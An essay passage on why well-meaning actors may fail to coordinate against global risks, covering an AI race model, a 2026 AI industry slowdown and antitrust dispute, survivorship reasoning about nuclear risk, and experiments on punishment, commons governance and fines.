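Arms races are dangerous mainly because somebody may use the weapons. In a race to build a powerful AI system, the haste may itself cause the disaster. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*, first published in 2013. They assume the following:

- Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1.
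- Precautions slow a team down. The team with the highest skill minus precaution builds the AI.
- The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works.

The letter *e* stands for enmity. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an *e* of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

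Suppose the teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses precaution *s*, the second team can win by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ. This is worth doing only if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, the value to the second team of letting the leader win when enmity is *e*. So the leader can raise its precautions to at most Δ/*e* without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With an enmity of 0.4 it is 50 percent, and with 0.2 or less the leader can take every precaution.

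The next table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the model, when enmity is 1.

| Teams | Range of skill (*μ*) | Nobody knows any team's skill, even their own | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 23% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 45% |

Extra teams make this race more dangerous because the leader is likely to have a smaller lead. The risk is lower when teams differ more in skill, since cutting corners on safety is then less likely to decide who wins. Surprisingly, the risk is higher when teams know where they stand, because teams that discover they are nearly tied lose most of the reason they had to be careful.

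The model also shows that a race requires little ill will. Suppose five teams, with a *μ* of 1, each think a rival's success would be 90 percent as good as their own. If they know each other's skill, the chance of disaster is still about 22 percent, even when the leader is as careful as the competition allows. The teams are certain to avoid disaster only if they don't care at all who wins.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later qualified the result about information. Using a more general model, they found that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposite effects. Teams can relax if they learn they are far apart, but they compete harder if they learn they are close. The original model contains both effects. For two teams with a *μ* of 1, discovering a lead of 0.9 lowers the risk from 50 to 10 percent, while discovering a lead of 0.1 raises it to 90 percent. The increases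 in risk outweigh the reductions on average in that model, but they need not do so in every race.

The model leaves out a lot, so its percentages can't be applied to any actual race. In the model, teams can't make agreements, merge or drop out, and the first AI determines the whole outcome. If the runner-up could catch up a month later, winning would be worth less and the teams would have less reason to hurry.

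### Why decent people might build it

Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) that people with normal values can have good reasons of their own to build a system they think could kill everyone, because most of the harm would fall on others.

In one of her examples, a person can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or an AI lawyer for $100. They care about humanity and believe that AI systems like this one are gradually taking power away from it. But one case makes little difference, so they hire the AI and save $9,900. In another example, a developer must decide whether to deploy the largest model yet. The developer believes that models become a threat to humanity at some size, and puts the chance that this one is big enough at 1 percent. Canceling the project would be a huge blow to the developer's career. If they value humanity's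 future less than ten times as much as their career, a 1 percent risk to that future matters less to them than a tenth of their career, so they deploy the model.

If 69 developers each took an independent 1 percent risk of causing a disaster, a risk that may sound tolerable, the chance of at least one disaster would be 50 percent.

Better character would change some of these decisions. Suppose a billion choices like the first one would together kill 8 billion people. Each choice's equal share is eight deaths, which no decent person would accept to save $9,900 if they worked it out. But Grace's second argument applies even to people who would do this calculation. If everyone believes that others will use dangerous systems enough to destroy humanity anyway, one more user does no further harm. Someone who would have banned the systems if the decision were theirs alone now has a reason to use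 them.

Grace's argument is weakest when the danger is near and obvious, because a developer who expects to die within the year gains little from a successful launch. She thinks many scenarios are different because the harm may take decades to arrive, and people usually care less about future strangers than about themselves. Many also say they don't mind whether humanity survives in the long run.

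### Trying to slow down together

In 2026, several leading AI developers said publicly that they wanted to slow down. In July, senior employees at some of them signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asking the government to support a global effort, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest companies had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

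If these statements were sincere, the companies were in something like an assurance game. A company that only wanted its rivals to slow down would have had reason to say the same things.

Some of the proposals didn't depend on trust. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators the same access as an employee, with offices, badges and laptops, and that OpenAI said it would follow. This would let outsiders see whether a company is as careful as it says, which is the kind of check Jervis wanted for armies. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing a joint body to test advanced models before release.

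A limit on the speed of AI development is harder, because a company that follows it alone falls behind. Amodei wanted the leading companies to agree on limits with the help of democratic governments, and hoped for agreements with authoritarian governments as well. He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest agreement to reach with authoritarian governments. A speed limit on AI systems that build improved versions of themselves would be much harder.

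American antitrust law was also a problem, because it restricts agreements between competitors to compete less. In his essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to allow certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. On 18 September, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that a joint slowdown would make those subscriptions less valuable.

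The complaint relies almost entirely on the companies' public statements. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", treating Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. It also uses the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. It does not allege that their safety concerns are fake.

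Huamani reports that the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down, not to any company slowing down by itself. But the July statement had said that slowing down alone was very difficult.

Regulators and courts have good reason to be suspicious of such agreements, though. Two shops that could both earn more by raising their prices together are in a prisoner's dilemma, and their customers are better off when they fail to cooperate. Antitrust law deliberately keeps sellers in that dilemma. A sincere safety agreement can look just like a cartel with a good excuse, so the companies, like the peaceful government with its weapons, had difficulty showing that their intentions were good.

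Many people thought the companies' request for an antitrust exemption was an excuse. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted their sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration's view was in effect that the companies wanted protection from competitors, judging by the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. An exemption did have some support in Congress, where senators had pursued a narrow one earlier in the year, before Amodei's essay, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

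The companies may not need an exemption. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves them more room to work together on safety than the dispute suggests. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One said industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. Congress would not have to change the law for companies to get one.

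Legislation would be another way out, since companies that obey the same law don't need a private agreement. The plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking for regulation. Amodei set out principles for such laws in a second essay, which Mowshowitz discussed on 2 December (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). They include risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators inside the companies, and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. But President Trump had already rejected the companies' calls for regulation in September, and an American law would not bind developers in China.

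### Three global risks compared

AI has something in common with both climate change and nuclear weapons, but good intentions face different obstacles in each case.

| | Climate change | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Billions of people and nearly 200 governments | Nine governments | A few companies and governments, for now |
| How acts combine | Mostly by sum | Worst single act | Worst single act for an uncontrollable system, sum for gradual harms |
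| Why well-meaning people add to the risk | Their own share seems tiny | They fear being caught unprepared | They fear that someone less careful will win |
| Can others see restraint? | Fairly well, from fuel use | Partly, since missiles are easier to count than warheads | Poorly, without access to the developers |

The worst-act rule applies to AI if a single uncontrollable system would be enough to cause a catastrophe. The number of people who could build such a system may grow as the technology spreads.

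Good intentions are, in one respect, a stronger safeguard against nuclear war than against dangerous AI. A leader who orders a first strike knows that it is an act of mass killing, while a developer who releases a dangerous model may sincerely believe that it is safe, or that it will protect people from a worse model.

### Disasters that didn't happen

Rivals have cooperated on serious dangers before, despite these obstacles. Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, think it is too narrow to treat global risks only as games like the prisoner's dilemma, because doing so draws attention to how groups fail and away from how they can achieve more than their members could separately.

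The best example of countries cooperating against a global risk is probably their protection of the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy it. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit the gases. Every member of the United Nations has since joined. Countries have phased out about 99 percent of the controlled substances, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by around 2040.

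Yang and Sandberg describe the scientists who raised the alarm as a committed minority, a small group that changes a larger group's behavior through persistence. They cite experiments in which about 25 percent of a group was enough to overturn a convention. A small number of determined people can evidently have a large effect, whether their intentions are good or bad.

But the ozone problem was easier than most. Only a few companies made most of the gases, and they could develop substitutes. The economist Scott Barrett has pointed out that the United States stood to gain from cutting its use even if nobody else did. The negotiators appealed to people's better nature, but they also changed countries' incentives. The treaty restricted trade in the gases with non-members, so joining became more attractive as more countries joined, and it paid poorer countries to switch.

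The pause in recombinant DNA research before the Asilomar conference was more voluntary, and as far as anyone knows scientists kept to it. That is encouraging, but they had to wait only about seven months, in a small field where most people worked at universities. Genentech, one of the first companies to sell products made with the technique, did not yet exist. Asking AI companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars to slow down for years is asking for much more.

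Restraint over biological weapons had a worse result. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and in 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned such weapons but had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, and some Soviet officials reportedly believed that the Americans were cheating too.

The most disputed evidence in *How good is humanity at coordination?* (Buck, 2020) is that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. One side takes this as a sign that people handle dangerous technology well. On this view, people may be careless about small dangers because those aren't worth the effort, but careful about large ones. The other side points to the many near misses and to accidental releases from biological weapons programmes. It suspects that people have mostly been lucky, and that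 their safety depends on which technologies happen to be within reach.

Rohin Shah, a researcher who joined the discussion, argued that so many near misses without a catastrophe suggest that something prevents the worst outcomes, even if nobody knows what it is. A reader replied that winning a poker game does not make someone a good player. The same reader also raised the problem of survivorship, which is that nobody would be left to count a disaster that killed everyone, so survivors will always find that no such disaster has happened.

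Another participant, Lukas Finnveden, worked out how much this might matter, using invented probabilities for a nuclear age. His example assumes that people are equally likely to be good or bad at handling dangerous technology.

| | Everyone survives | 5% survive | Nobody survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are good at it | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| People are bad at it | 10% | 20% | 70% |

You find that everyone has survived. Taken at face value, this is seven times as likely if people are good at avoiding catastrophe, so the chance that they are good at it rises from 50 to 87.5 percent.

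But suppose you reason as though you were a random person among those left alive. You could not be in a world where everyone had died, and you were unlikely to be one of the few survivors in the middle column. If people are good at it, the chance of finding yourself in an undamaged world is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2 × 0.05), or about 99 percent. If they are bad at it, the chance is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2 × 0.05), or about 91 percent. Because these chances are so close, finding yourself in an undamaged world raises the chance that people are good at it to only 52 percent.

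Philosophers disagree about which reasoning is right. On one rival view, your existence is evidence for worlds with more people, which exactly cancels the effect and restores the 87.5 percent. Finnveden also pointed out that the lower figure depends on comparing yourself only with people alive after the danger. If you include everyone who has ever lived, most of the effect disappears.

Shah observed that survivorship matters much less for smaller disasters. If every failure would have killed a tenth of humanity instead of nearly everyone, almost as many people would be around to notice a failure as a success, and even the more pessimistic way of reasoning gives an 87 percent chance that people are good at avoiding disaster. Shah thought that most nuclear or biological catastrophes would have been closer to this size than to extinction. If so, the fact that none has happened is evidence that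 people have been doing something right.

The 81 years without nuclear war since 1945 are only limited evidence of safety. If the risk had been 5 percent a year, the chance of such a long record would have been less than 2 percent, so the risk was probably lower than that. But the chance would have been 44 percent with a yearly risk of 1 percent and 92 percent with a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, so the record favours the lower figure by only about two to one. Over the next century, a yearly risk of 0.1 percent adds up to about a 10 percent chance of nuclear war, while a yearly risk of 1 percent makes war more likely than not.

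## Whether good institutions need good people

Fear can keep the peace between rivals who don't trust each other, and the treaty that protected the ozone layer worked partly by making it costly for countries to stay out. If incentives can work this well, perhaps a society with the right rules would be safe whatever its people were like, and Premise 1 would hardly matter.

### A nation of devils

Mandeville (1732), in *The Fable of the Bees or Private Vices, Publick Benefits*, tells of a beehive that grows rich on vanity, greed and fraud. When the bees suddenly become honest, lawyers and locksmiths have no work, nobody buys luxuries, and the hive dwindles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Mandeville*, he thought prosperity depends on harnessing people's selfish and even vicious passions. But he set a condition, quoted in the Grub Street Project's *Bernard Mandeville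 (1670–1733)*, that vices become benefits through "the dextrous Management of a skilful Politician". This leaves open why a politician as vicious as everyone else would use that skill for the public's benefit.

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that a merchant who seeks only his own profit often, though not always, serves society without meaning to, as if led by an invisible hand. He also warned that when people in the same trade meet, they tend to end up plotting to raise prices, and he wanted governments to provide justice, defence and public works. In his earlier book, *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he wrote that a society can survive without affection between its members, but not if they are always ready to injure one another. So on Smith's account, merchants can do without kindness, but they must either be unwilling to harm others or have a government that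 restrains them.

In the *First Supplement* to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant claimed that even a nation of devils could set up a state if they were intelligent. Each devil wants laws for his own protection but would secretly like to be exempt from them. A good constitution would set these selfish wishes against each other, so that the devils behaved in public as if they didn't have them. This would change their outward behaviour without making them good, though Kant expected good laws to improve people's morals in time.

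The main objection is that somebody has to make the rules and enforce them, and enforcement is a public good. Suppose 1,000 devils each lose 20 coins a year to theft, and a police force that costs 5,000 coins a year would stop the theft. If they all pay 5 coins, each is 15 coins better off. But one devil's 5 coins pay for only a thousandth of the policing, and even if that prevents a thousandth of the thefts, it saves him just 0.02 coins. So he keeps his money, and so does everyone else.

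A tax would solve this, but the tax collectors and the police would be devils too. Kant could reply that a clever constitution gives each official a reason to expose the others, but that works only as long as officials gain more by exposing a crook than by joining him. Kant himself had written in a 1784 essay that people need a master to make them obey the law, but that the master is also a human being who needs one. He thought solving this problem would take good will as well as knowledge and experience.

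### People who punish at a loss

Experiments suggest that many people will pay for enforcement even when they have nothing to gain. In 2002, Fehr and Gächter reported a version of their public goods game in which 240 students changed groups every round and never met the same person twice. A player could spend 1 token to take 3 tokens from somebody else. If a punished free rider then behaved better, only strangers could benefit, whereas in the earlier version, with fixed groups, the punisher might have benefited too.

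Even so, 84 percent of the students punished somebody at least once. In the last round without punishment, 59 percent gave nothing, whereas in the last round with it, 78 percent gave at least 15 of their 20 tokens.

A few such people can be enough. A player who keeps all 20 tokens gains 12 by doing so. If one other player is known to spend 5 tokens on punishing any free rider, a free rider loses 15 and ends up 3 tokens worse off. One determined punisher could therefore make three selfish players contribute everything, and if they believed the threat, the punisher would never have to spend any tokens. *The nature of human altruism* (2003) concludes from experimental evidence that, depending on the environment, a minority of altruists can force a selfish majority to cooperate, or a few egoists can lead many altruists to defect.

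Punishment is expensive when people use it. Sigmund points out in *Punish or perish?* that players in Fehr and Gächter's experiment usually earned less on average in rounds with punishment than in rounds without it. Each token spent on punishment destroys 4 tokens in total, while each token contributed makes the group only 0.6 tokens richer. Even the smallest punishment, which uses one token, therefore cancels the gain from almost 7 contributed tokens.

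It also creates a new kind of free rider, someone who contributes to the public good but leaves the punishing to others. Sigmund describes how this can undo cooperation over many generations:

1. In a population of punishers, anyone who refuses to contribute does badly.
2. People who contribute but never punish do as well as the punishers, and slightly better whenever there is somebody to punish.
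3. They gradually replace the punishers, until too few are left to deter free riders.
4. Free riders spread, and contributions collapse.

Punishing the people who don't punish would only move the problem up a level, since somebody would have to pay for that too.

Most societies instead pay for enforcement in advance, through taxes. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* compares punishing free riders directly with paying into a shared fund that punishes them. When players who didn't pay for enforcement could also be punished, players came to prefer the shared fund. Free riding fell, but the groups also earned less.

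Paying enforcers can also undermine cooperation. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* reports on an experiment with 950 people, in which one player received $20 and could keep it all or share it equally with a second. In some versions, a third player could take up to $10 from the first, whatever the first had done. Offering the third player a bonus for punishing undermined sharing. One possible reason is that first players expected to be punished even if they shared. If the punisher takes $10 only from people who don't share, the first player ends up with $10 either way. If the punisher takes $10 from everyone to earn the bonus, the first player ends up with nothing after sharing but $10 after keeping the money. A police force that profits from every fine may have the same effect if people expect it to fine the innocent.

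### Punishing the generous

Most of the early punishment experiments took place in Western Europe and the United States. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, this time in fixed groups of four for ten rounds. In every city, students punished people who gave less than they did. In some cities, they were about as harsh toward people who gave the same or more.

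The table shows average contributions out of 20 tokens in seven of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students in Muscat gave about twice as much as students in Melbourne when nobody could punish, but less than the Melbourne students when punishment was possible. So people's willingness to contribute was a poor guide to how well they would do once they could enforce contributions. Whom they punished mattered much more. Across the 16 cities, contributions under punishment were lower where students punished cooperators more (rank correlation −0.90). Punishment clearly or probably raised contributions in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five.

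Revenge explains some of this. Students who had lost tokens to punishment in one round were more likely to punish cooperators in the next, perhaps because they guessed who had punished them. Some may also have resented generous players for making them look bad.

Herrmann and colleagues found less punishment of cooperators in countries where the rule of law is strong and people strongly disapprove of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. They conclude that informal punishment works better alongside good courts and police than as a substitute for them. The study sampled students in 16 cities, which is a small number for comparing cultures, and students in one city don't represent a whole country. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a society can make up for bad institutions by letting its citizens discipline one another.

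Even people who punish only those who do less than their share can cause harm if the shared task is a bad one. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, players in groups of four could contribute to a project that lost money. In one version, each unit contributed paid back only 0.2 to each player, or 0.8 in total. Players contributed an average of 0.7 units a round when they could not punish each other and 3.4 when they could. High contributors punishing low contributors accounted for most of the punishment, as in ordinary public goods games, even though contributing less was better for the group here.

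### Communities that govern themselves

Hardin thought that herdsmen on a common pasture would ruin it unless somebody coerced them. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying people who had managed shared resources without outside coercion. She and her colleagues read accounts of more than 500 fisheries, irrigation systems and other such resources, and coded the best-documented cases. Of 44 groups of coastal fishers, 33 had worked out their own rules about who could fish where and how, while 11 had no organisation. In Nepal, where the researchers eventually collected data on 229 irrigation systems, those run by farmers generally produced more rice, distributed water more fairly and stayed in better repair than those run by the government.

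Ostrom looked for particular rules that successful communities had in common, but the rules varied too much from place to place. She found broader regularities instead, which she called design principles. Communities that lasted tended to have:

- clear limits on what the resource is and who may use it
- rules that suit local conditions and match people's costs to their benefits
- a say in the rules for most of the people they affect
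- monitors who are users themselves or answer to the users
- penalties that start low and rise for repeat offenders
- quick and cheap ways to settle disputes
- a government that respects their right to make rules
- several layers of organisation, if the resource is part of a larger system

Boundaries depend least on trust, since a fence also keeps out thieves. Low penalties for first offences depend on it much more, because they make sense if most offenders are normally willing to cooperate and need only a reminder. A purely selfish user would treat a small fine as the price of taking more. Giving users a say helps only if most of them want the resource to last. Monitoring can partly replace trust, but it also creates trust, because conditional cooperators are more willing to hold back if they can see others doing so.

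Economists have often assumed that communities could sustain cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating permanently after the first offence, as the conditional players in Skyrms's calculation do. Ostrom and her colleagues found no community that did this. It would be a poor strategy for people who sometimes make mistakes. If 100 farmers each broke a rule by accident once in ten years, cooperation would probably end within weeks.

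Ostrom also tested the effect of talking in a laboratory game where eight people shared a resource that they could easily overuse. Strangers who couldn't communicate overused it even more than selfish players would be expected to. When they could fine one another but not talk, they spent so much on fines that most of the gain disappeared. Groups that talked first and chose their own system of fines did best, earning 90 percent of the maximum possible, even after paying the fines.

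A later review of more than 100 studies found that about two-thirds supported the design principles. That does not prove the principles cause success, because communities whose members already trust one another may adopt them more easily. There is also evidence that character matters. Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt had fishers on a Brazilian lake play a public goods game, then measured the holes in their nets. Those who gave more in the game used nets with larger holes, which let young fish escape and breed. Ostrom warned against too much optimism, since many groups have tried and failed to protect a shared resource.

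### Honesty and the rules people grow up with

Institutions may also affect how good people become. *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies* (Gächter and Schulz, 2016) measured the honesty of 2,568 students in 23 countries. Each student rolled a die twice in private and was asked to report the first roll. Reporting a number from 1 to 5 earned that many units of money, and reporting a 6 earned nothing. Nobody could check an individual report, but honest students would have claimed 2.5 units on average, and students who cared only about money would all have claimed 5.

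Students in countries with relatively little corruption, tax evasion and political fraud claimed 3.17 units on average, compared with 3.53 in countries with more. Both groups took less than half of the extra money they could have gained by lying, about 27 percent in the first group and about 41 percent in the second.

Many students seem to have bent the rules rather than ignored them. Anyone who reported the better of their two rolls would claim 3.47 units on average, close to the figure for the more corrupt countries. Gächter and Schulz suggest that this kind of cheating lets people still see themselves as honest. The share who lied to get the maximum averaged about 16 percent and had no clear connection with corruption. Countries differed more in how many students were completely honest.

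Corrupt institutions may make people dishonest, but a dishonest population could also produce corrupt officials and bring up dishonest children. Gächter and Schulz used corruption figures from 2003, at least eight years before the experiment, so the students can't have caused the corruption. Their parents and grandparents might have, though. Claims were lower in countries that had placed stronger limits on their rulers' power in the 1890s, but that could reflect an even older culture. Gächter and Schulz think that norms and institutions probably shaped each other. If so, a society could get stuck with bad versions of both, since each helps to sustain the other.

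### When a fine becomes a price

A rule can also weaken the motive it relies on. David Hume advised designing governments as if everyone were a knave. The economist Samuel Bowles argues in *The Moral Economy* (2016) that this advice can backfire, because people treated as knaves may start to act like them. Economists call this crowding out. If a fine gives people a selfish reason to contribute 4 more tokens but weakens their conscience enough that they contribute 6 fewer, contributions fall by 2.

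The best-known example comes from ten daycare centres in Haifa, Israel. Gneezy and Rustichini (1998), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted how many parents collected their children late, which forced a teacher to stay behind. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a small fine of about $3, while the other four made no change. Late arrivals roughly doubled when the fine came in and stayed high after the centres dropped it, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's summary of the paper.

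Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, describe the usual explanation, that the fine turned the teacher's extra time into something parents could buy. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting could now feel that they had paid for it. They may also have inferred that being late was not very serious, since the worst that could happen was a $3 fine.

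A French city had the opposite experience when it fined parents for lateness. Parents joined a working group that helped prepare the scheme. The city justified the fine by the trouble that late parents caused the staff, not by the cost. The amount depended on the family's income and how late they were, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. These features may explain the different result, because they made the fine hard to mistake for a price, though it is hard to say which mattered most.

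Other experiments also suggest that people respond to what they think a penalty means. Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach had one player send money to another, who could send some back. Some senders could threaten to fine the receiver for returning too little. Receivers returned the largest share when the sender could have threatened a fine but chose not to, and the smallest when the sender threatened one.

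In Colombia, Juan-Camilo Cardenas and colleagues had villagers play a game about how much wood to take from a forest. In some villages the players could talk, and in others the researchers imposed a limit, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round. Villagers under the limit took more wood than those who could talk. At those odds, a penalty deters a selfish person only if it is more than 16 times what they gain by cheating. The rule was therefore a weak deterrent, and it may also have made people feel less responsible for holding back.

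Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes reviewed 50 experiments in 2012 and found that incentives often weakened people's better motives but sometimes strengthened them. So the risk of crowding out depends on how an incentive is designed, and governments needn't give up fines because of it. A tax system with no penalties would soon be in trouble, because honest taxpayers would see cheats go unpunished.

### When good conduct adds up

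Intelligent devils might manage a simple market. Protecting a fishery or a court system from them would be much harder, because at some point somebody has to enforce a rule when it doesn't pay. Institutions can make do with fewer good people than Premise 1 assumes if those people can enforce the rules, but their efforts are more likely to add up under certain conditions:

- People can see whether others are doing their share. Among 178 groups of forest users that Ostrom and colleagues studied, more monitoring went with denser forests.
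- Those who punish aim at the right people. Punishment nearly doubled contributions in Boston, but it did nothing for them in Muscat, where students also punished cooperators.
- The norm they enforce is a good one. In the game with the losing project, punishment made groups poorer by making them more cooperative.
- Somebody pays for enforcement, and the enforcers don't profit from punishing the innocent. A shared fund reduced free riding, while bonuses for punishing undermined cooperation.
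- The people who have to follow the rules see them as fair. Groups that chose their own fines got close to the best possible result in Ostrom's laboratory, and the French parents, who had helped to prepare their fine, did not treat it as a price.
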